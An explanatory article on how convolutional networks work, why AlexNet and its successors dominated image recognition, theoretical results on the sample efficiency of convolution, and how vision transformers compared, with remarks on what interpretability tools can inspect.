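# Why convolutional networks dominated computer vision, and how interpretability tools treat them

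## Convolution, attention and the parts of an image classifier

A convolutional neural network is a neural network, used mostly for images, whose main layers apply the same small set of weights at every position of their input. Engineers were using such networks to recognise characters in the 1990s, as Dumoulin and Visin recount in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), but the networks came to dominate computer vision only after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, won the recognition contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Convolution was still the dominant design in 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, introduced the vision transformer, which relates the parts of an image to each other through a different operation, self-attention. Researchers built most of the early tools for interpretability, the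 study of what happens inside a trained network, between 2012 and 2020, and designed them around convolutional layers. How much these tools can find depends on what those layers do and how much of a classifier's computation happens in its other parts.

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers (red, green and blue). Each layer turns the grids it receives into a new stack of grids, until the last layer outputs one score for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the right class tends to get the highest score. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of such classifiers called ResNet. In the 34-layer version, the first layer turns a 224×224-pixel image into 64 grids of 112×112 numbers. The grids then shrink to 56×56, 28×28,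 14×14 and finally 7×7, while their number rises from 64 to 512. The end of the chain turns those 512 grids into 1,000 class scores.

### The convolutional layer

All but one of the 34 layers with weights in that chain are convolutional. In the notation of Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, such a layer computes

$$H_{o,i,j} = \sum_{c}\;\sum_{|a|,\,|b|\,\le\,\Delta} X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}\;K_{o,c,a,b} \;+\; u_o$$

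where $X$ is the input, $H$ the output, $c$ counts the input channels and $o$ the output channels. In words: lay a small window over position $(i,j)$, multiply every number under the window, in every input channel, by its own weight, add up the products, and add a constant $u_o$, the bias. $\Delta$ sets the size of the window, so that $\Delta = 1$ means 3×3. The weights for one output channel $o$ make up one filter, and the spatial pattern of those weights is its kernel. A layer with 64 filters has 64 output channels, and the grid of values that one channel produces over an image is its feature map.

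A case in Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* is small enough to do by hand. It has two input channels and a 2×2 window. In the top-left corner the first channel holds 0, 1, 3, 4 against weights of 0, 1, 2, 3, which gives 19. The second holds 1, 2, 4, 5 against weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, which gives 37, and the output at that position is their sum, 56. (Strictly speaking this is cross-correlation, since a mathematician's convolution flips the kernel first. Because training sets the weights anyway, the flip makes no difference to what a layer can learn.)

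The size of the output map depends on two more settings. Stride is the distance between one position of the window and the next, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. With input width $n$, window width $k$, stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

$$n_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{n + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A 3×3 window with a stride of 1 and one ring of zeros therefore leaves the size unchanged. ResNet's first layer has a 7×7 window, a stride of 2 and three rings of zeros, which reduces a 224×224 input to 112×112. The next layer is a pooling layer, which also slides a window over each map but has no weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, and average pooling keeps the mean. ResNet uses 3×3 max pooling with a stride of 2, which reduces the maps to 56×56.

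Each value in a later map depends on a wider piece of the image. That piece is the value's receptive field. For a plain chain of layers with windows $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The first 3×3 layer of ResNet comes after the 7×7 layer and the pooling layer, so each of its values depends on a square 1 + 6 + 2·2 + 2·4 = 19 pixels wide. For the last feature maps, the same authors calculate widths of 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 (a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014) and 483 in the 50-layer ResNet. The ResNet figure is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so every value in the final 7×7 maps can in principle depend on every pixel. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective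 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A cell of a late feature map therefore corresponds to a neighbourhood in the image, but only loosely.

### What locality and weight sharing save

A convolutional layer is local, meaning each output depends only on a small window of the input, and it shares its weights between positions. A fully connected layer instead has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. One of ResNet's early layers, which takes 64 feature maps of 56×56 and returns 64 maps of the same size, shows how many weights each restriction saves. The counts below are simple calculations that ignore biases and borders.

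| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (56·56·64)² | about 40 billion |
| Local 3×3 windows, no sharing | 56·56·9·64·64 | about 116 million |
| Shared weights, no locality | 111²·64·64 | about 50 million |
| 3×3 convolution | 9·64·64 | 36,864 |

Locality reduces the number of weights from 40 billion to 116 million, a factor of about 348, because each output now draws on 9 positions instead of 3,136. Sharing then reduces it to 36,864, a factor of 3,136, because every position uses the same set of weights. Dive into Deep Learning applies the two restrictions in the opposite order, for a megapixel image. If sharing comes first here, the layer still connects every position to every other, so it needs one weight per offset for each pair of channels, with offsets running from −55 to 55 in both directions. Sharing then accounts for a factor of roughly 800 and locality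 for about 1,400. How much each restriction contributes therefore depends on the order, but either one alone leaves at least 50 million weights.

Locality cuts computation, but sharing doesn't. The 3×3 convolution still multiplies 36,864 weights at each of 3,136 positions, for the same 116 million multiplications as the unshared local layer. Sharing instead cuts the number of weights to learn, and therefore the number of examples needed to learn them. A fully connected network takes no account of which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way before training would give similar results, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out. Such a network also has to learn from data that a cat on the left and a cat on the right are the same thing, a weakness that lecture notes from Princeton University attribute to its disregard for spatial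 structure. A convolutional layer is built to use neighbouring pixels together and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Researchers use the term inductive bias for a preference like this, which is present in a model or its training before any data is used.

### When the object moves

Suppose an image is black except for a bright 2×2 square, and a filter consists of four weights of 1. The feature map peaks at 4 where the window covers the square. Now move the square three rows down and two columns to the right. The peak moves three rows down and two columns to the right as well, and the rest of the map goes with it. This is translation equivariance. Write $T_v$ for a shift by $v$, and a function $f$ is equivariant if

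$$f(T_v X) = T_v f(X)$$

A function $f$ is translation invariant if $f(T_v X) = f(X)$, meaning that shifting the input does not change the output. The largest value in the map above is invariant and equals 4 both before and after the square moves. This value indicates that a square is present, but locating it requires the equivariant map.

Weight sharing and equivariance are the same requirement. The proof in Dive into Deep Learning feeds a linear layer an image with a single bright pixel, so the response shows the weights attached to that pixel. If the response must move with the pixel, those weights must be the same everywhere. Locality does not follow from this argument, and Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, calls it an independent design choice.

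Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. The proof assumes an infinite grid, but an actual image has edges, and near them a shift pushes part of the pattern out of the frame. As Weiler notes, a layer with a stride above 1 also loses exact equivariance, except for shifts by multiples of the stride. The strides in a ResNet multiply to 32, so moving an object by 5 pixels can change the values in the last feature maps as well as their positions. Pooling reduces this effect a little, since the maximum over a small window often stays the same after a small shift.

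### The parts that are not convolutions

Convolutional layers have an activation function between them, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, two convolutional layers in a row would amount to one convolution with a larger window, and adding layers would help very little.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel by subtracting the channel's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, fixed averages replace them, so the network evaluates a different function from the one that was optimised, as Thickstun points out in his lecture notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*. Kaiming He and colleagues apply batch normalisation after every convolution and before the activation function.

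A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so the block only has to learn the difference between $x$ and $y$. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced it because deeper networks had been doing worse than shallower ones, even on the training data. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

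The head is the part after the last convolutional block that turns features into class scores. In ResNet it begins with global average pooling, which replaces each 7×7 feature map with its mean and so reduces the 34-layer network's final stack to 512 numbers. A fully connected layer with 512 × 1,000 weights computes the scores from these, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging discards position, as an exercise in Dive into Deep Learning illustrates by placing a digit in one of nine cells and asking which cell it is in. If the image's edges wrap around, a classifier that averages its feature maps cannot determine the cell, but one with a different head could do so from the same maps. Two networks with identical convolutional layers may therefore differ in whether position affects their decisions, and inspecting their filters would not reveal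 the difference.

### Tokens, self-attention and the residual stream

A vision transformer keeps the skip connections and replaces the convolutions with self-attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut the image into square patches. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each (16·16·3). A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector called a patch token. Self-attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the network adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to every token to encode its place in the image. When training begins, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. The network also has a class token, which starts out the same for every image, and the head computes the class scores from the class token's final state.

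Information passes between tokens through self-attention. An attention head multiplies each token by three learned matrices and gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then computes

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. $A_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ has in the new information for token $i$, and the shares for each $i$ add up to 1. With 197 tokens every attention head yields a table of 197×197 such weights per image. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, hence 144 tables. The contrast with a kernel is sharp. After training, a kernel holds the same weights for every image and reaches only its neighbours, whereas attention weights change with the image and can link opposite corners in the very first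 layer.

Attention layers alternate with MLPs. Each MLP is a pair of fully connected layers with an activation function between them, and it processes every token separately with the same weights. Thickstun compares this to the deeper ResNets, whose blocks mix 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, though he calls the analogy very loose. The 3×3 convolutions correspond to attention because they combine positions, and the 1×1 convolutions correspond to the fully connected layers because they combine channels at a single position.

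Written out, with $z$ for the tokens and LN for a normalisation of each token's vector, one block of the transformer is

$$z' = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Both steps add to the tokens rather than replacing them, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The final class token is its starting vector plus everything the attention layers and MLPs added to it. Researchers can therefore split a class score into those contributions, apart from the effect of one last normalisation. ResNet's sums are harder to split this way because a ReLU follows each addition.

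### Three questions about a trained network

People who examine how a classifier works mostly want to know one of three things. One is where in the image the evidence for a prediction lay. The usual tool for this is an attribution map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image the prediction depended on. Many of these maps start from late feature maps and treat each grid cell as representing the patch of image beneath it. This is a fair approximation at best, because a cell's receptive field is larger than that patch.

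Other tools show what a unit, meaning a single channel or neuron, responds to. They can collect the images that activate it most, or synthesise an image that does (feature visualisation). Both methods assume that the single unit is the right thing to study. Dive into Deep Learning warns against taking this for granted, because training makes channels useful jointly, and a direction across many channels may be what detects edges. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find such directions.

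The remaining question is how units combine into a computation. Convolutional layers have an advantage here because their weights show part of the answer. For two neighbouring layers, $K_{o,c}$ is a small grid of numbers that gives the influence of channel $c$ on channel $o$ at each offset. Skip connections complicate this by adding contributions from much earlier layers, which the grid doesn't include. A vision transformer has no such fixed grid between positions, because it computes its attention weights for each image.

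## AlexNet, 2012: why convolution won

The design behind AlexNet dates back to 1980, when Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the neocognitron, an early convolutional network that he trained without labels. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues combined convolutional layers with backpropagation, an algorithm that uses labelled examples to calculate how the network's error depends on each weight. Their digit readers led to LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers with 5×5 windows, followed by two fully connected layers. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), LeNet-5 has 60,000 weights and needs 341,000 multiplications per image, and cash machines used LeNet to read the digits on deposited cheques.

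AlexNet follows the same plan with about 1,000 times as many weights and 2,000 times as many multiplications. Convolution therefore can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not in 1990, though it may still explain why the network that broke through was convolutional. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these two questions.

In the years between, most vision researchers worked with features they designed by hand. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), who built AlexNet, wrote a prologue for the reissue of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In it they recall that, at about the time of their own success, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

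### The contest

The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its usual measure is top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet's entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had 26.2%.

The 15.3% error, however, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger release of ImageNet with 15 million images in 22,000 categories. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, and an average of five such networks had 16.4%. Since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, the five-network figure is probably the fairest comparison, and it still leaves a lead of 9.8 points. Krizhevsky and colleagues found similar gaps on other data. Their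 network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest data, against 25.7% for the best published method, and 40.9% on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, against 60.9%.

All the entrants could train on the same photographs, so the size of ImageNet can't by itself explain the gap between first and second place, although the winning network could hardly have existed without a dataset that large.

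### Eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer applies 96 filters of 11×11 pixels with a stride of 4 and produces 96 feature maps of 55×55. The paper gives an input width of 224 pixels, which would yield only 54 positions per row without padding. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives 227, which yields 55. Max pooling reduces the maps to 27×27. The second layer applies 256 filters of 5×5, and another pooling step reduces the maps to 13×13. Three layers of 3×3 filters follow, with 384, 384 and 256 channels, and a last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 6×6.

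AlexNet's final feature maps contain 9,216 numbers in total. The first fully connected layer turns them into 4,096 numbers, the next into another 4,096, and the last into 1,000 class scores. AlexNet gives each of the 36 positions in each map its own weights, whereas ResNet averages each final map.

The network was too large for one graphics card's memory, so its builders put half of each layer's channels on one card and half on another, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. As a result, the first-layer filters on one card responded to edges and patterns mostly regardless of colour, while those on the other responded mostly to colour. The same division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

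*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) lists the number of weights and arithmetic operations in each layer. An operation is one multiplication or one addition. The shares below are calculated from these figures.

| Layer | Weights | Share of weights | Operations per image | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 35,000 | 0.06% | 211 million | 15% |
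| Convolutional 2 | 307,000 | 0.5% | 448 million | 31% |
| Convolutional 3 | 885,000 | 1.5% | 299 million | 21% |
| Convolutional 4 | 663,000 | 1.1% | 224 million | 15% |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,000 | 0.7% | 150 million | 10% |
| Fully connected 1 | 38 million | 62% | 75 million | 5% |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 million | 28% | 34 million | 2% |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 million | 7% | 8 million | 1% |

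The convolutional layers hold about 2.3 million of the 61 million weights, or 4%, but perform about 92% of the operations because they share weights across positions. The first layer uses each weight at 55·55 = 3,025 positions, and the last three convolutional layers use each of theirs at 169, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight once per image. Krizhevsky later based a training method on this imbalance. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) proposes giving each processor its own batch of images for the convolutional layers, which have few weights to synchronize, and dividing the fully connected layers' weights among the processors.

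AlexNet's convolutional layers held few of its weights but still mattered to its accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the network worse, and that removing a middle one lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points. They add that no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the parameters, which is approximately right (the third has 1.5% in the table). They took the drop in accuracy as evidence for depth. It is weaker evidence for convolution, because they did not report the same test on the fully connected layers, and removing a convolutional layer also makes the network shallower.

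*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* describes a pruning experiment that repeatedly deleted the weights closest to zero and retrained the rest. This shrank AlexNet to a ninth of its size and left its top-5 error at 19.7%. The two largest fully connected layers kept only 9% of their weights, while the convolutional layers kept between 35% and 84%, so most of the weights in the fully connected layers were evidently dispensable. But those layers still held about 87% of the weights that remained, so the experiment doesn't justify studying only the convolutional filters, which do most of AlexNet's arithmetic but hold a small share of its weights.

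### What the other ingredients contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues changed a good deal besides the size of the network, and they measured several of the changes one at a time.

| Change | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two graphics cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Local response normalisation | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Pooling windows that overlap | −0.4 | −0.3 |
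| Random colour shifts during training | more than −1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | −2.6 | −1.8 |

(Local response normalisation reduces a value when other channels are active at the same position. Later networks used batch normalisation instead.) No single row shows a gain close to the lead of roughly 10 points. The gains may not add up to it either, because they were measured in different comparisons, partly on different data.

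The table omits the changes that probably mattered most, because they determined whether a network this large was practical. ReLU was one of these changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs, a four-layer convolutional network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh, an older activation function that flattens out for large inputs. Training AlexNet took five to six days even with ReLU, and its builders say they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

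Overfitting was the other obstacle. Each label picks one of 1,000 classes, which gives about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels gave about 12 million bits to train a network with 60 million weights. In their slides for the contest's workshop, which have the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote, "It overfits a lot." They reduced overfitting in two main ways. First, they trained on random 224×224 crops of 256×256 images and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. Second, they used dropout, which sets each output of the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half during training, so that no unit can rely on the presence of any other.

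Both remedies seem to address the fully connected head more than the convolutional filters. Dropout acts only on the head. AlexNet treats all positions alike up to its last feature maps, but the head has separate weights for each position. It therefore needs examples of objects in shifted positions, which the random crops supply. The crops should matter less to a network that treats all positions alike throughout. This is an inference from the architecture, since the team did not train a version with an averaging head for comparison.

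"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" argues that recognising objects is so complex that even ImageNet cannot specify the task, so the model needs prior knowledge to make up for the missing examples. Convolution supplies two assumptions, which the paper calls "strong and mostly correct": the same kinds of patterns occur all over an image, and pixels depend mainly on their neighbours. Because of these assumptions, the paper expects the best possible convolutional network to be slightly worse than the best possible fully connected one. It therefore treats convolution as a restriction that helps while data and computing power are scarce, a view that experiments with the vision transformer later tested.

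The AlexNet paper includes no comparison with a fully connected network trained on the same images, so its experiments measure the value of many parts of AlexNet but not of convolution itself.

### The hardware explanation

A different explanation is hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks, which first lost and then won. Backpropagation and deep convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but the processors of the time executed instructions one at a time and repeatedly waited for data from memory. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which need many simple calculations at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and animation,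 could do these calculations in parallel. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This explains AlexNet's timing well. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own fast GPU code for convolution, and they say that the memory of their two 3-gigabyte cards and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the network's size. But in their epilogue, they call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient." The roles of hardware and data are hard to separate, because a network that large would have overfitted on the older datasets, and nobody could have trained it on ImageNet with the older machines.

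The hardware account explains less about why convolution beat other kinds of neural network. A fully connected layer is a single matrix multiplication, so a GPU suits it at least as well. Convolution does need less memory. A fully connected version of AlexNet's first layer would take up about 175 gigabytes, far more than the two cards could hold. But any computer with limited memory would favour the smaller layer, and the saving comes from convolution's assumptions about images, so it supports both explanations.

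Hooker's argument is more persuasive for the years after 2012. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks use unusual operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and similar chips. Engineers also kept optimising hardware for convolutional networks, which can reinforce an early lead. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 survey, advised chip designers to concentrate on convolutional layers and noted that recurrent networks, a rival family for sequences, had received little such attention. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which chip makers now optimise for, and warns that text diffusion models may lose out for lack of efficient hardware.

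The hardware lottery argument can show that capsule networks were at a disadvantage, but not that they would have won on hardware designed for them. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared on different machines.

### How many examples the assumptions save

The AlexNet paper left open how much convolution itself helps, and theorists have tried to settle the question. Convolutional networks cannot represent better functions than fully connected ones, because a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting the distant connections to zero and using the same remaining weights at every position. If the fully connected network does worse in practice, training must fail to find those weights.

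Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, turned this observation into a proof. They start from a symmetry of the training algorithm, which is easiest to see in linear regression. Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ the labels, $w_t$ the weights after $t$ steps and $\eta$ the step size. Gradient descent then computes

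$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta X\,(X^\top w_t - y)$$

If we rotate every input by the same rotation $U$, so that $X$ becomes $UX$, and start from $Uw_0$ instead of $w_0$, the weights after every step are $Uw_t$, because $U^\top U$ is the identity and the rotation cancels inside the bracket. Rotated weights applied to a rotated test input give the original prediction. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no direction, then $Uw_0$ is as likely a start as $w_0$. Training therefore works as well on rotated data as on the original. The same reasoning applies to each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network, however deep or wide the rest is.

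"Rotation" here means mixing all of an image's pixel values together in a way that preserves the distances between images, not turning the picture. This would make the image unrecognisable to a person. Scrambling pixel positions is therefore only one of many changes that make no difference to a fully connected network trained in this way.

A small example shows why that is a disadvantage. Suppose an input is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, which is either +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Adding up the list solves the task. But an algorithm with the rotation symmetry can use only the inner products between a test input and the training inputs. After fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of all test inputs have their non-zero entry in a position where no training input had one. All their inner products are zero, so the algorithm can do no better than chance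 on them, and its overall error is at least one quarter. A network that used the same weight at every position could apply what it learned at one position to all the others.

The main theorem gives a larger gap. The inputs are now $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is

$$y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2 \;>\; x_{d+1}^2 + \dots + x_{2d}^2 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

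so the task is to tell which half of the list has more energy. Any algorithm with the rotation symmetry must learn every rotated version of this rule with the same number of examples. Rotating Gaussian noise gives Gaussian noise again, so the inputs contain no hint about which version applies, and only the labels can reveal it. A rotation in this space has on the order of $d^2$ free parameters, and each label carries at most one bit. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. A two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with $d$ at all.

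Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which networks classified 32×32 colour images by whether the first colour channel has more energy than the second. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units, on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

The proof covers ordinary gradient descent and several variants of it, but not Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam has a weaker symmetry, covering only reorderings of the pixels. For this case the paper uses a one-dimensional black image with two white pixels, which are either adjacent or separated by one pixel. A method that ignores pixel order needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its error below one quarter on images of $d$ pixels, which means at least 100 examples for 1,000 pixels. Nine examples are enough for a convolutional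 network to get every case right with 99% probability, whatever the length of the image.

These results compare networks that have both of convolution's restrictions with networks that have neither. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separate the two by adding a locally connected network, which looks at small windows but has different weights for each one. All three networks face the same task. The inputs are $4d$ Gaussian numbers, and the target, apart from a cap on its size, is

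$$h^*(x) = \frac{1}{d}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(x_{2i-1}^2 - x_{2i}^2\big)\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(x_{2d+2i-1}^2 - x_{2d+2i}^2\big)\right)$$

The numbers come in $2d$ neighbouring pairs, and each pair contributes the difference of its squares.

| Network | Local windows | Shared weights | Examples, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | yes | yes | $\log^2 d$ are enough |
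| Locally connected | yes | no | at least order $d$, and about $d$ are enough |
| Fully connected | no | no | at least order $d^2$ |

Doubling the input size therefore quadruples the minimum number of training examples for a fully connected network and doubles it for a locally connected one, while the convolutional network needs only a few more.

Symmetry again explains the steps between the rows. Swapping the two numbers in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's contribution. At the start of training, a locally connected network isn't biased toward either order in any of its windows, so it would learn equally well if any selection of pairs in the target were swapped. It has to learn the order from examples separately for each of the $2d$ pairs, which takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. A convolutional network applies one filter to all pairs, so it has to learn the order only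 once. A fully connected network also has to learn which numbers form a pair, and its training with ordinary gradient descent is symmetric under all rotations of the input.

These rates should not be read as estimates for ImageNet. The inputs are pure noise, without edges or objects, and Wang and Wu chose a target that has locality and sharing built in. The windows in their networks are two numbers wide and do not overlap. The two sides of the comparison also treat training differently. The minimum numbers of examples hold for networks trained by gradient descent (or, for the locally connected network, Adam). The sufficient numbers hold for the weights that best fit the data under a penalty on large weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find those weights. Li and colleagues have a smaller gap of this kind, because gradient descent on the last layer is enough for their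 convolutional network. The theorems do show that the two assumptions can vastly reduce the number of examples needed for a task that satisfies them. How closely photographs satisfy them has to be tested empirically.

Wang and Wu also show that, contrary to a common belief, a convolutional network with local windows can relate distant parts of its input. For example, a network whose filters cover two numbers at a time with a stride of 2 can pick out the fourth of eight numbers in three layers. The first layer keeps the second number in each pair, which leaves numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The next layer does the same, leaving 4 and 8, and the last keeps the first of these. Twelve layers would be enough for 4,096 numbers. In an experiment with inputs of that length, a six-layer network with windows of four learned from only 400 examples to add the first number to the last. A small fully connected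 network and ordinary linear regression both fitted the training data but failed on new inputs. So depth and downsampling can make up for locality, at least when the answer depends on only a few positions.

### Deeper networks and borrowed features

After 2012 the contest was among convolutional networks, and the error kept falling. In 2014 VGG reached a top-5 error of 7.3% and GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, reached 6.7%. ResNet won in 2015 with 3.6%. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* says ResNet exceeded human accuracy, while Krizhevsky and colleagues say more cautiously that networks had come "quite close to human performance" on static images.

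The three designs add depth in different ways. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and uses 3×3 windows throughout. Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one 5×5 window, with 18 weights per pair of channels instead of 25, and they allow an extra activation function in between. GoogLeNet has 22 layers. Most are in modules that apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step side by side and then stack the resulting maps, so each module works at several scales. The 1×1 filters also reduce the number of channels before the larger filters, which then need fewer weights. ResNet's skip connections made it possible to train 152 layers.

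The distribution of weights between layers also changed. VGG-16 was even more imbalanced than AlexNet, with about 90% of its 138 million weights in three fully connected layers that perform less than 1% of the operations. From GoogLeNet onwards, the convolutional layers held most of the weights as well as performing most of the operations. The 152-layer ResNet has 60 million weights, about as many as AlexNet, but performs 11.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with AlexNet's 724 million. An analysis of only the convolutional layers therefore omits far fewer weights in a ResNet than in AlexNet or VGG, although the head still determines how the network uses position.

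The trained layers soon proved useful for other tasks. The AlexNet team had already noticed that the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer work as a description of an image. When they searched for the training images whose numbers were closest to those of a test image, they found the same kinds of object, such as dogs or elephants, in a variety of poses, even though the pixels had little in common. Their contest entry also contained an early case of fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one task continues training on another. The network that started from ImageNet's 22,000 categories had an error of 16.6% on the contest's 1,000 classes, compared with 18.2% for the standard one. (It also had a sixth convolutional layer, so not all of the gain came from the earlier training.)

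Object detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it, was among the first tasks to benefit. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced in 2014, cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each image, ran each one through a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and classified the resulting features. Better classifiers then led to better detectors. Kaiming He and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with a ResNet in an existing detection system and raised its score on COCO, a standard detection dataset, by a relative 28%.

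Segmentation requires a class for every pixel, but AlexNet's head outputs only a single list of scores. In 2015 Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell solved this by rewriting the fully connected layers of trained classifiers as convolutions. A fully connected layer that reads a 6×6 grid is equivalent to a filter with a 6×6 window, and that filter can slide when the image is larger. The network then produces a coarse map of scores for each class, which further layers enlarge to the size of the image.

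By 2017, anyone could download trained versions of the main ImageNet networks for the common software libraries. Few laboratories had to train such a network from scratch, and researchers studying what these networks had learned could all examine the same few sets of weights.

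## The Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt: whether convolution was necessary

The builders of AlexNet expected convolution to help most while training images and computing power were scarce. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this with the vision transformer (ViT), which can relate any two image patches in its first layer but has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Many researchers concluded from the results that transformers make better use of large datasets than convolutional networks do, but later experiments found that much of the difference came from training methods and design details unrelated to attention.

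### Accuracy by dataset size

The team pretrained the networks on three datasets: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network scored the correct class highest. The three networks have 86, 307 and 632 million weights.

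| Pretraining data | Images | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Huge, 14-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not given |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the Large network did worse than the Base one, and the transformers scored a few points below ResNets of comparable size. The transformers overtook the ResNets when trained on the two bigger datasets.

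The three datasets differ in images and classes as well as size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M. A ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a 50-layer ResNet of about the same speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

The crossover fits the AlexNet team's view of convolution as built-in knowledge, which helps when examples are few and becomes redundant, or even lowers accuracy somewhat, when there are many. The sample-complexity theorems predict convolution's advantage with few examples, but not whether or where the two curves cross.

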